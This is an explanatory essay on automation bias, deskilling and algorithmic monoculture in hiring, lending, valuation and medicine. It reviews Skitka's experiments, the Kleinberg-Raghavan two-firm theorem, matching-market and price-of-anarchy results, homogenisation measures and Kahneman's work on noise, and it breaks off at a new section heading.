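# Automation bias and user agency when many people rely on one algorithm

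## What changes when one algorithm advises many people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Psychologists have mostly studied it in one person working with one machine. But hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies often buy the same software, so a recommendation that misleads one person may also reach hundreds of others making the same kind of decision. Computer scientists and philosophers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Research on the two subjects developed separately, but both bear on how a person decides what to do with a recommendation.

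### The algorithm recommends and a person decides

In most high-stakes uses, the algorithm produces a score, diagnosis, ranking or price, and a person called the operator then makes or signs the decision. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, such as a patient, applicant or tenant.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, gives the usual reasons for dividing the work this way. Full automation raises safety, ethical and legal objections, while purely manual work wastes time and allows mistakes. Regulators and professional bodies also tend to favor this division. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that humans should make the final decisions, and the EU's AI Act, which classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight.

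The simplest way for operators to share an algorithm is to use the same product. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) report in *Picking on the Same Person* that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor of hiring software, HireVue. A vendor may tailor its system to each client, so clients of the same vendor do not necessarily get the same recommendation. Products with different names may also use the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Developers may also train separate models on the same data, so a gap in the data affects all of them.

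*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined monoculture as decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover similar systems with common parts, which makes it more useful to anyone buying software. The opposite is algorithmic polyculture, in which decision-makers rely on different algorithms or on their own separate judgements. Polyculture is harder to achieve than the number of suppliers suggests. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers, so an organisation that hires a second vendor may not get an independent second opinion.

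Agreement alone proves little, though, because systems may agree when they are all right or when they all fail on the same hard cases. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* points out that any claim that systems agree too much depends on first choosing how much agreement to expect from independent ones. Before there were algorithms, hiring managers with the same needs or prejudices also often turned down the same applicants.

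### Ten valuers and one estimate

Property valuation is a convenient example because the algorithm, called an automated valuation model, outputs a single number, its estimate of what a property is worth. Six US agencies set quality rules for these models in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). They observed that mortgage lenders were increasingly using the models, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each had their own. Some commenters on the draft wanted the rules to bind developers, arguing that lenders have no control over how developers build the models. The agencies left the duty with the lenders and the firms that package mortgages into securities. The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants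 Take Note* (2025).

Valuers themselves are in a similar position. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has had a binding standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, since 9 March 2026. In it, Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) expect most members to use third-party systems and ask them to guard against complacency about the technology.

Suppose a homeowner applies to ten lenders for a loan, and each lender asks a different valuer to value the house. All ten valuers see the same automated estimate of $460,000. The house would actually sell for $400,000 because it has subsidence, which is missing from the model's data.

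One valuer might sign off on $460,000 without looking further while the other nine inspect the house and come in near $400,000. One lender has a bad valuation, but anybody who compares it with the other nine reports will find the mistake. This failure could happen just as easily if that valuer were the model's only customer.

Now suppose all ten valuers sign off on the model's figure of $460,000. The average is $460,000 as well, and a lender who asks a second valuer for reassurance will get the same figure. The ten reports look like independent evidence but provide only as much evidence as one. The valuers need not have been lazy. If the model usually comes closer to the sale price than a valuer does, each of them had a good reason to accept its figure, and the harm comes from all ten doing so at once.

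Valuers can also lose the ability to recognise an error, even while every estimate is still correct. A valuer catches a wrong figure by comparing it with their own sense of local prices, an inspection or a colleague's opinion. If years of working from the estimate have weakened that sense of prices, the fee no longer covers an inspection, and the colleague is relying on the same estimate, the valuer has nothing to compare the figure with. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system that does it. But a valuer can keep the skill and still lack the time or information to use it.

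*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial control rooms. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Where the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the computer.

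Each of these harms needs its own evidence. An experiment in which people obey a false alarm does not show that a whole profession will make the same mistake, and ten matching valuations do not show that the valuers have lost their skills.

### Following, checking and refusing

The standard terms for errors of reliance come from a research programme that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran with colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, the programme's final report, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The valuer who signs off $460,000 makes a commission error. If the software normally flags unusual properties for closer inspection but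 does not flag this one, and the valuer therefore misses the cracks in the wall, that is an omission error.

One of Skitka's experiments measured both kinds of error. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other times, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

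It isn't clear that the students trusted the aid too much. They rated it roughly 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, and they did better overall than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right. A system can therefore produce new kinds of error and still reduce the total. The students also had true readings in front of them the whole time, which a valuer can't count on having.

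Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A valuer who never looks at the inspection photographs may be complacent even if every estimate that month is sound. Researchers disagree about how much complacency differs from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model of both based on attention, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because getting people to check more often may not change what they do when the evidence conflicts with the system's output.

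People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement over a more accurate algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. An example is a valuer who has ignored the model ever since seeing it misprice a farmhouse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. The corresponding behaviours are under-reliance, which means rejecting right recommendations, and over-reliance, which means accepting wrong ones. Over-reliance currently gets more attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, attributes this to the errors of current AI systems, which tend to look plausible and so don't put users on guard as an outright failure would.

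An override is any decision by the operator to depart from the recommendation, whether or not that decision is correct. It would be right to override the $460,000 estimate but wrong to override a sound estimate for the house next door, so counting overrides is not enough to tell whether operators are judging well.

### Whose agency

Operator agency is the operator's real ability to form a judgement, act on it and answer for it. This takes more than permission to change the algorithm's figure. A valuer who has that permission but has not had time to visit the house cannot form a judgement worth acting on. A valuer who has visited will still hesitate to change the figure if they must defend every change to a manager but never have to defend accepting it.

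Formal and real control can most easily differ over who answers for the decision. RICS holds that the surveyor takes responsibility for the result, which the AI system cannot do. In medicine, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* treats the question of who is responsible for an AI-assisted misdiagnosis as legally and philosophically unsettled, and warns that the person nominally in charge may become less able to catch the system's errors over time. An operator could then remain fully liable for decisions while having very little control over them.

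The homeowner also has agency, but of another kind, and can repair the subsidence, dispute the figure, or try an eleventh lender. Much of the writing on monoculture and agency is about people in the homeowner's position. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, ask whether a shared algorithm stops job applicants from improving their chances by effort, or tempts them to polish whatever the algorithm measures. They find considerations on both sides and no compelling reason to prefer polyculture. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, are more worried. They describe a widely used algorithm as a bottleneck that people must pass through to reach jobs or housing, and judge its severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it limits access.

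Neither argument supports a conclusion about operators, because their agency can fall while that of the people they assess rises, or the reverse. If a lender forbade its valuers to depart from the algorithm's estimate but published what the estimate depends on, the valuers would lose agency, while homeowners would know better than before what to repair. Complete discretion would give valuers plenty of agency but leave a homeowner with little if the valuer was stubborn.

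### Where the ideas come from

The study of automation bias began with cockpits and control rooms. Airlines and regulators had automated flight to reduce human error, and Skitka's group studied whether the automation was causing new errors. Bainbridge wrote about process industries, where computers ran the plant in normal conditions and people were supposed to take over when something went wrong. She cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour.

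"Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, which means a region can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Computer security borrowed the comparison. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used it most explicitly, to argue against the dominance of Microsoft. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper's central observation is that a spare machine protects against a random fault, but more machines with the same weakness don't help against an attack that can reach them all. The ten valuers are in much the same position as those spare machines.

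Kleinberg and Raghavan carried the idea over to hiring and lending, and argued that a shared algorithm can do harm there even without any sudden shock. Hedden and Raghavan caution against leaning on the farming analogy at all. (Manish Raghavan is an author of both papers.)

Studies of automation bias tend to leave out what happens when many people share an algorithm, and models of shared algorithms tend to leave out users who disagree with them. In Skitka's flying experiment, each student sat alone in a cubicle, so the experiment could not show what happens when a thousand people use the same aid. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a firm that adopts the algorithm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available, and nobody in the firm disagrees with the ranking. Whether a shared algorithm leads people to the same decisions depends on how often users disagree with it and whether they are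 right when they do.

### Four positions and five questions

Critics of monoculture, in which many decision-makers share one algorithm, follow Kleinberg and Raghavan in arguing that the group can do worse than if each member had judged separately, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one of them. Defenders such as Hedden and Raghavan reply that the common objections mostly fail, and that uniform decisions replace noise (unwanted variation between judgements of the same case) with consistency and may make discrimination easier to find. Others focus on the operator, arguing that people who defer to a system day after day lose the competence and independence they need to exercise their final say. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly echoes this view in its account of automation bias. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, hold that reliance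 varies with the task, the workload and the system's design, so the same operator may trust a system too readily in some settings but not in others.

They part on five questions:

- Do people follow wrong advice, or ignore right advice?
- Does shared advice make decisions, and the errors in them, more alike?
- Do people who rely on an algorithm lose the ability to judge without it?
- Can the way an organisation arranges the work protect independent judgement?
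- Does having the final say give operators real control?

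## The case that sharing an algorithm makes decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each have a good reason to switch from hiring managers to the same, more accurate algorithm, and then hire worse people, on average, than they did before. If only one firm adopted the algorithm, it could expect to hire better people.

Critics also argue that sharing an algorithm can harm applicants. If the algorithm underrates someone, every firm that uses it underrates the same person, who may then find no work anywhere. One can accept either argument without the other.

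### Two firms and one ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms. Neither firm can see these values, so each relies on a ranking that may contain mistakes.

Each of two firms can get a ranking of job candidates from its own hiring manager, with accuracy H, or buy one from the only vendor, whose algorithm has a higher accuracy, A. The two managers are equally accurate but make their mistakes independently. If both firms buy from the vendor, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

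The two firms hire in random order. The first firm takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer they get. In the model, social welfare is the sum of the true values of the two people hired.

The model makes only weak assumptions about the rankings. A small change in accuracy must change the chance of each possible ranking only slightly, and a ranking must approach the true order as its accuracy rises without limit. Higher accuracy must also lead to a better first choice, even after a rival has already hired somebody.

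### The two conditions

The theorem needs two further conditions. One is a "preference for the first position". Suppose two equally accurate managers rank the same candidates independently and put different people at the top. At least one of them has made a mistake. The condition is that a manager's first choice is still better, on average, than the same manager's second choice. Call the two rankings π and σ, and write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the candidates whom π puts first and second. Then:

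E(π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁) > 0

Here E means the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Kleinberg and Raghavan explain the condition with a hiring committee that has two posts to fill. The committee ranks the candidates and hires its first choice. It can then hire its second choice, or meet again, rank all the candidates afresh and hire the highest-ranked one still available. If the same person tops the new list, the committee hires the new second choice, who is on average as good as the old one. If somebody else tops it, the committee gets a first choice instead of a second choice, which is an improvement under this condition. Similarly, the firm that hires second would rather have a fresh ranking than a copy of the one its rival used, provided both are equally accurate.

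The other condition is a "preference for weaker competition". The firm that hires second does better if its rival chose from a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Let σ be a ranking of higher accuracy, and let π and τ be independent rankings of lower accuracy. Write top(π − c) for the value of the highest candidate on π once candidate c has gone, and let σ₁ and τ₁ now stand for the candidates at the top of those rankings. Then:

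E(top(π − σ₁)) < E(top(π − τ₁))

### Why both firms adopt the algorithm and lose

According to the theorem, no matter how accurate the managers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm benefits from adopting regardless of what its rival does, even though both firms would do better if neither adopted it.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the managers and a firm's rival already uses it, the firm would rather keep its own manager. The choice makes no difference if the firm hires first, but if it hires second, an independent ranking is better than a copy of its rival's. A perfect algorithm would be worth using even if the rival used it too. So between these two levels of accuracy, there must be one at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or with its own manager.

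At that accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well by using it too or by keeping its manager. By the second condition, a firm that keeps its manager does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival also keeps a manager. Both firms are therefore worse off sharing the algorithm than if both had kept their managers.

The last step is to make the algorithm very slightly more accurate again. Adopting it is now strictly better when the rival has also adopted it, and the loss is slightly smaller but remains. When the rival has kept its manager, adopting was already better, because the two rankings are then independent and the algorithm's is more accurate.

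Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Each driver is right to take the new road, given what the others are doing, and the congestion comes from all of them taking it.

### A worked example

The size of the loss depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. A standard description is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

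Pr(π) = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions hold in this model whatever the candidates are worth.

In one example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, managers have an accuracy of 2, and an algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2. A manager ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

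| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm gets more by using the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 1.239 each, less than the 1.241 each had before.

When both firms switch to the algorithm, the firm that hires second loses slightly more than the firm that hires first gains. The first firm can expect 1.478 instead of 1.429, because the algorithm is better at picking the top candidate. The second can expect 1.000 instead of 1.054, because it no longer has a fresh ranking of its own and has to take the next name on a list that its rival has already used.

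The loss is tiny, about 0.003 per firm before rounding, or 0.2%. It occurs only if the algorithm is a little better than the managers. If the algorithm's accuracy were below about 2.14, a firm in this example would keep its manager once its rival had adopted the algorithm. Above about 2.22, both firms would gain from sharing it. Between those two figures, the loss stays below 1%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in a different example, with three candidates whose values vary evenly around zero and normally distributed errors. A candidate has a negative value if they would cost more in wages than they produce. When they allowed negative values, Kleinberg and Raghavan could also construct cases in which the firms would make a gain with their managers but a loss with the shared algorithm. The loss is much smaller in their example with three firms and four candidates, where each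 firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with managers.

The loss disappears under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description of ranking errors. This model fills a ranking from the top down, and each remaining candidate's chance of taking the next place is proportional to exp(θx), where x is the candidate's value and θ is the ranking's accuracy. Once the first firm has hired somebody, each remaining candidate's chance of being hired next is the same whether the second firm uses the same ranking or a new, equally accurate one. Each firm should therefore use the most accurate ranking it can get. With some other patterns of error and 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

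The theorem therefore shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, but not that it usually does. How often it does harm depends on how real managers and software make mistakes. The Mallows model, for instance, ignores the size of the gap between candidates, so a manager is as likely to swap two neighbours in the true order when one is much better as when they are nearly equal. Real managers presumably find candidates easier to rank when the gap is large. A firm would also find it very hard to notice a loss of a fraction of a percent in its own hiring records.

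### Many firms

The advantage of independent judgement can be much larger when there are many firms. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg modelled a labour market with many employers, more applicants than jobs, and applicants who have their own preferences among the employers. Each employer sees an applicant's true value plus random error. Under monoculture the error is the same for every employer, so they all see the same score for a given applicant, while under polyculture each employer's error is independent.

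The market settles into a stable matching, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. In this model every employer ends up with the same cut-off score, and each applicant takes the job they like best among the employers that scored them above it. An applicant therefore gets a job under monoculture if their only score is above the cut-off, and under polyculture if the highest of their many scores is.

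When there are many employers, an applicant gains little advantage over others from being badly overrated by one of them, because almost everybody gets overrated by somebody, and by about the same amount. Suppose Alice's true value is 80 and Bob's is 70, and each employer's error can be anything up to 20 points in either direction, with every size of error equally likely. If they each get one score, Bob's will be higher than Alice's about 28% of the time. If 50 employers score them independently, Alice's highest score will be about 99 and Bob's about 89, and Bob's will almost never be higher.

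Peng and Garg proved that when each employer judges applicants separately (polyculture), adding employers moves the chance of getting a job towards 100% for every applicant good enough to deserve one of the available places, and towards zero for everyone else. This happens even if employers share no information. When all employers use the same algorithm (monoculture), adding employers makes no difference because each applicant still has only one score, and some good applicants always miss out. With enough employers, polyculture therefore selects better applicants than monoculture, even if each employer's own judgement is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

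The proof requires very large errors to be rare enough, as they are when errors follow a normal distribution or have a fixed maximum size. If they are more common, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects whether one employer made a huge error. The same two researchers found in follow-up work that the result reverses in this case, and that in the limit polyculture assigns jobs at random.

Peng and Garg also made the comparison with real data, using simple machine-learning models in place of employers' judgements. Five imaginary firms, with 1,000 places each, tried to select people with incomes above a threshold from 13,593 people in a census dataset for Texas. Each model used only two facts about a person. Peng and Garg formed 50 sets of five models of similar accuracy. For each set, they compared a mixed market, in which each firm used a different model, with five uniform markets, in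 which all the firms used the same one. Selection was more accurate in the mixed market than in any of the uniform markets in 47 of the 50 sets. In California this was true of only 19 sets, though the mixed market was more accurate than the average of the uniform markets in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the California errors may not have met the condition on large errors.

Hedden and Raghavan object that the assumption of independence is unrealistic for people as well as for software. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and asking 50 managers who share a prejudice doesn't remove it. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm could in principle combine many independent assessments, although someone would first have to collect them.

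The same assumption matters for operators. In these models, a hiring manager improves the outcome only by making different mistakes from everyone else. Managers who mostly follow the algorithm's ranking add no more independent evidence than the ten valuers who all approved the same estimate.

### How large the loss can be

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the outcome could get when firms choose for themselves. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos answered this in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* for a more general version of the two-firm model that allows any number of firms and any number of sources of advice, some shared and some private.

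The "price of anarchy" is the best total the firms could achieve divided by their total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing only its own source of advice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most 2, so selfish choices give the firms at least half of the best possible total, however many firms there are.

The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement, keeping the order of hiring the same. Each firm hires a particular person in the best arrangement, but in the equilibrium another firm may have hired that person before its turn. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium's total is also at least half of that value, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value belongs to people who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each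 firm in that position could switch to the advice it would have used in the best arrangement and expect to hire somebody at least as good. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best arrangement's total.

Half is still a lot to lose, but the bound covers the worst possible case. The example that comes close to it has a huge pool of applicants, only two of whom have any value, and those two are almost equally good. One source of advice always identifies the better of the two and ranks everybody else at random. The other reliably puts both near the top, in no particular order. Every firm uses the first source, hoping to hire the better one, and the other good candidate almost always goes unhired. Both sources are shared, so the firms would rely on a single algorithm even in the best arrangement, and the loss comes from their all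 choosing the wrong one.

The result suggests modest losses in ordinary cases, and Hedden and Raghavan cite it to argue that market forces limit the damage. If a shared algorithm keeps overlooking good candidates, a firm can profit by looking for them itself.

This reassurance assumes that firms can choose their source of advice. They cannot in Peng and Garg's comparison, where every firm either uses the common algorithm or doesn't, and a manager whose head office has already bought the software is in much the same position. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how large the loss is in Peng and Garg's model. The reassurance also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which excludes the cases where sharing turns a gain into a loss.

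The advice must also be "stochastically consistent". Roughly, this means that for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates are. The Mallows model and many common patterns of random error meet this requirement, but a source that systematically underrates one group may not. If there is no limit on how far the advice can depart from consistency, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For smaller departures, Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound of 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², where δ measures the size of the departure. A δ of 0.1 raises the bound from 2 to about 2.2, and a δ of 0.5 raises it to 5.

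### The same people turned away everywhere

All of these results measure the average quality of the people hired. A shared algorithm could leave that average unchanged and still treat some applicants very badly. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, make the moral case against this, and they begin with a surprising concession. A manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces is being arbitrary, but in their view this alone does not wrong the applicants. They define an arbitrary rule as one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, and an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own aims efficiently. (Racial discrimination does wrong applicants, but for a different reason.)

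An applicant rejected for not wearing purple shoelaces can apply elsewhere, unless every employer has the same rule. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting a person out of a large part of the job or credit market does serious harm because it limits what they can do with their life, so it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves employers' interests may not be justified if the harm is great enough. The severity of the harm depends on how many decision-makers use the rule and how much the opportunity matters.

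Separate models trained on the same data can also shut out the same people. If a dataset of past borrowers includes only a few graduates of a small college, and all of them happen to have defaulted, each model could learn to reject that college's graduates. For this reason, Creel and Hellman doubt that breaking up a dominant vendor would be enough, though they would welcome it.

One proposal is to choose at random among models that are about equally good. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. An employer has no reason to prefer either model. But if every employer uses the first one, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks a model at random, Juan and Alice will both get some interviews, and each employer will still find nine of the ten qualified applicants.

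Bommasani and colleagues turned this concern into something researchers can measure. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker a person deals with fails that person, for example by rejecting them or by misjudging their case. Outcome homogenisation is the rate of systemic failure divided by the rate to expect if the decisions were unrelated:

H = Pr(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

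Here k is the number of decision-makers, and each f is the share of people that one decision-maker fails. (This H is unrelated to the accuracy of the hiring managers.) A value of 0 means that nobody is failed by every decision-maker, 1 means that this happens about as often as expected by chance, and anything above 1 means that it happens more often.

For example, suppose two lenders each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, both would reject the same 9% of applicants. If they both reject the same 18%, H is 2. If they use the same algorithm with the same threshold, they both reject the same 30%, and H is about 3.3.

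The division lets researchers compare systems with different failure rates. Without it, a less accurate set of systems would nearly always look more homogeneous because it fails more people. But the division also means that H can rise while fewer people are harmed. If the two lenders start rejecting only 10% of applicants, but still reject the same people as each other, H rises to 10. So it's worth reporting the number of people who fail everywhere alongside H.

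A high H also doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. Every law firm will reject an applicant who hasn't passed the bar exam, with or without an algorithm. The formula applies equally well to human decisions, so it can help researchers compare a shared algorithm with the managers it replaces.

### Whether more people go without a job

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not, in itself, leave more people unemployed. If 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Only one firm can hire the top-ranked applicant, so the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. A rejection from one firm therefore doesn't mean a rejection from all of them. Peng and Garg had already made this point with their model, in which the cut-off score is lower under monoculture because employers still have the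 same number of places to fill.

A shared algorithm could still change who is left without a job. It seems more likely that one algorithm is prejudiced against a particular group than that 90 different algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but deny that it settles the matter, because under polyculture a person can be rejected by every firm without ranking last on any list. With 90 different algorithms, somebody could come second on every list and still not get a job, if each firm has a different first choice.

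They check this with three candidates and two jobs. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, so the chance is one in three either way. Different assumptions about prejudice change the answer. If every available algorithm puts some group or other at the bottom, sharing one of them could shut that whole group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that prejudiced, sharing one guarantees that no whole group misses out, which a mixture doesn't.

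The reply is convincing for jobs, as long as employers fill the posts they have, because the number of jobs is fixed and each person takes only one. If either condition fails, a shared algorithm can shut more people out. In Hedden and Raghavan's example of film awards, the number of awards may be fixed, but one actor could win them all if every jury used the same ranking.

The number of people who pass an early screening test can vary even when the number of jobs is fixed. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers. In their analysis, any applicant who scored above 0.5 passed, regardless of how many others did. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% did not pass for any of them, which is more than chance would predict. The researchers think employers are very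 unlikely to consider anyone who doesn't pass. But they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and could not see whom the employers hired, so the finding doesn't show that fewer people got jobs.

How much this matters depends on the value of getting through the screening. Hedden and Raghavan think it is usually worth little to somebody who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement and perhaps interview practice. Their reply weakens Creel and Hellman's argument less if the same person is always turned away at this stage, because it concerns the total number of people without jobs, while Juan's complaint is that he never gets considered.

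Loans are a harder case. Suppose three lenders each lend to anyone who scores above a threshold, and each rejects 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, only 2.7% of applicants will fail to find a lender. If they share an algorithm and a threshold, 30% will. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that this comparison assumes more loans under polyculture, whereas in practice lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, which is why they treat lending as similar to hiring. But a lender that can't find enough acceptable borrowers can invest the money in something else, so the number of loans may well fall. Whether that is bad depends on the borrowers, because three independent lenders will also approve more people who can't repay.

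The reply is weakest for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies. If several agencies use the same faulty algorithm to decide who qualifies, a disabled person it wrongly rejects may lose housing support, a care allowance and a travel pass together, and nobody else receives them instead. Similarly, if software misses a patient's tumour, a second doctor who relies on the same software may miss it too, and no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

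## The case that uniform decisions are better decisions

A second doctor can correct the first only if their judgements differ, but unwanted differences make a patient's treatment or a customer's price depend on who happened to handle the case. Defenders of standardised decisions argue that this unwanted variation, called noise, does more damage than most organisations realise, and that a shared algorithm can remove it. They also point to evidence that formulas and AI systems often judge better than the people who overrule them.

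### Bias and noise

Suppose five valuers separately value a house that would sell for $400,000. Their figures are $380,000, $400,000, $410,000, $430,000 and $430,000. Bias is the average error, which here is an overestimate of $10,000. Noise is the spread of the valuations around their own average. Measured as a standard deviation, it is about $19,000 here.

A common measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. The total always splits into two parts:

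mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The five errors, in thousands of dollars, are −20, 0, 10, 30 and 30, and their mean square is 460. Bias contributes 100 and noise 360. If all five valuers had said $410,000, the mean square would have fallen to 100, even though nobody would have known any more about the house. Correcting the bias and leaving the noise would only have reduced it to 360.

An organisation can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people and comparing their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said his interest in noise came from an experiment with routine cases at an insurance company.

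strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the results. When two underwriters priced an identical policy, the median difference between them was 55%. For claims adjusters deciding what to pay on an identical claim, it was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

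Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* uses quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average, to explain why pricing errors don't cancel out. The low quote may win business that loses money, and the high one may send a good customer to a competitor. The insurer could lose money on both even if its average price is right.

Some of this variation comes from people who are generally strict or lenient, and a manager could correct for that. But according to Econlib, Kahneman and his co-authors think much more of it is "pattern noise", which means that different people react differently to particular cases. One valuer may be generous to old cottages and hard on new flats, while a colleague does the reverse. Their averages would match even though they disagreed about nearly every property. Giving both of them the same rule would reduce that disagreement,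 but telling either to be stricter wouldn't.

An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same inputs has no noise of this kind, though some algorithms behave unpredictably, as Hedden and Raghavan mention. Even a consistent algorithm removes noise from the final decisions only if operators follow it. If each underwriter adjusts the recommended price by instinct, the noise comes back.

The argument is strongest inside one organisation, where customers can reasonably expect the same answer from any member of staff. It doesn't show that competing insurers should all charge the same price, which would require a reason for the decision to be the same everywhere. There is such a reason in criminal sentencing. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Diagnosis and eligibility for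 public benefits are similar, because whether someone has a disease or meets the legal conditions doesn't depend on which office they visit.

### Formulas against experts

Consistency would be worth little if the algorithm predicted badly. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with statistical prediction in a 1954 book, and researchers have repeated the comparison many times since. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe two ways of combining the facts about a case. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns them into a prediction. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the clinical one.

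*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of health and behaviour, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. It was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. But a formula that only equals an expert may still be the better choice, because it is usually cheaper and treats everyone the same way.

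These studies compare ways of combining information, so they don't imply that people should stop collecting it. An interviewer's rating can be one of the numbers in the equation. A valuer could inspect the house and enter any cracks in the walls, and the model would then calculate their effect on the price.

The evidence that algorithms outperform unaided judgement does not show that everybody should use the same one. Ten hospitals could each replace clinical judgement with their own equation and all become more accurate. A defender of monoculture still has to explain why having only one algorithm is better.

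### Managers who overruled a hiring test

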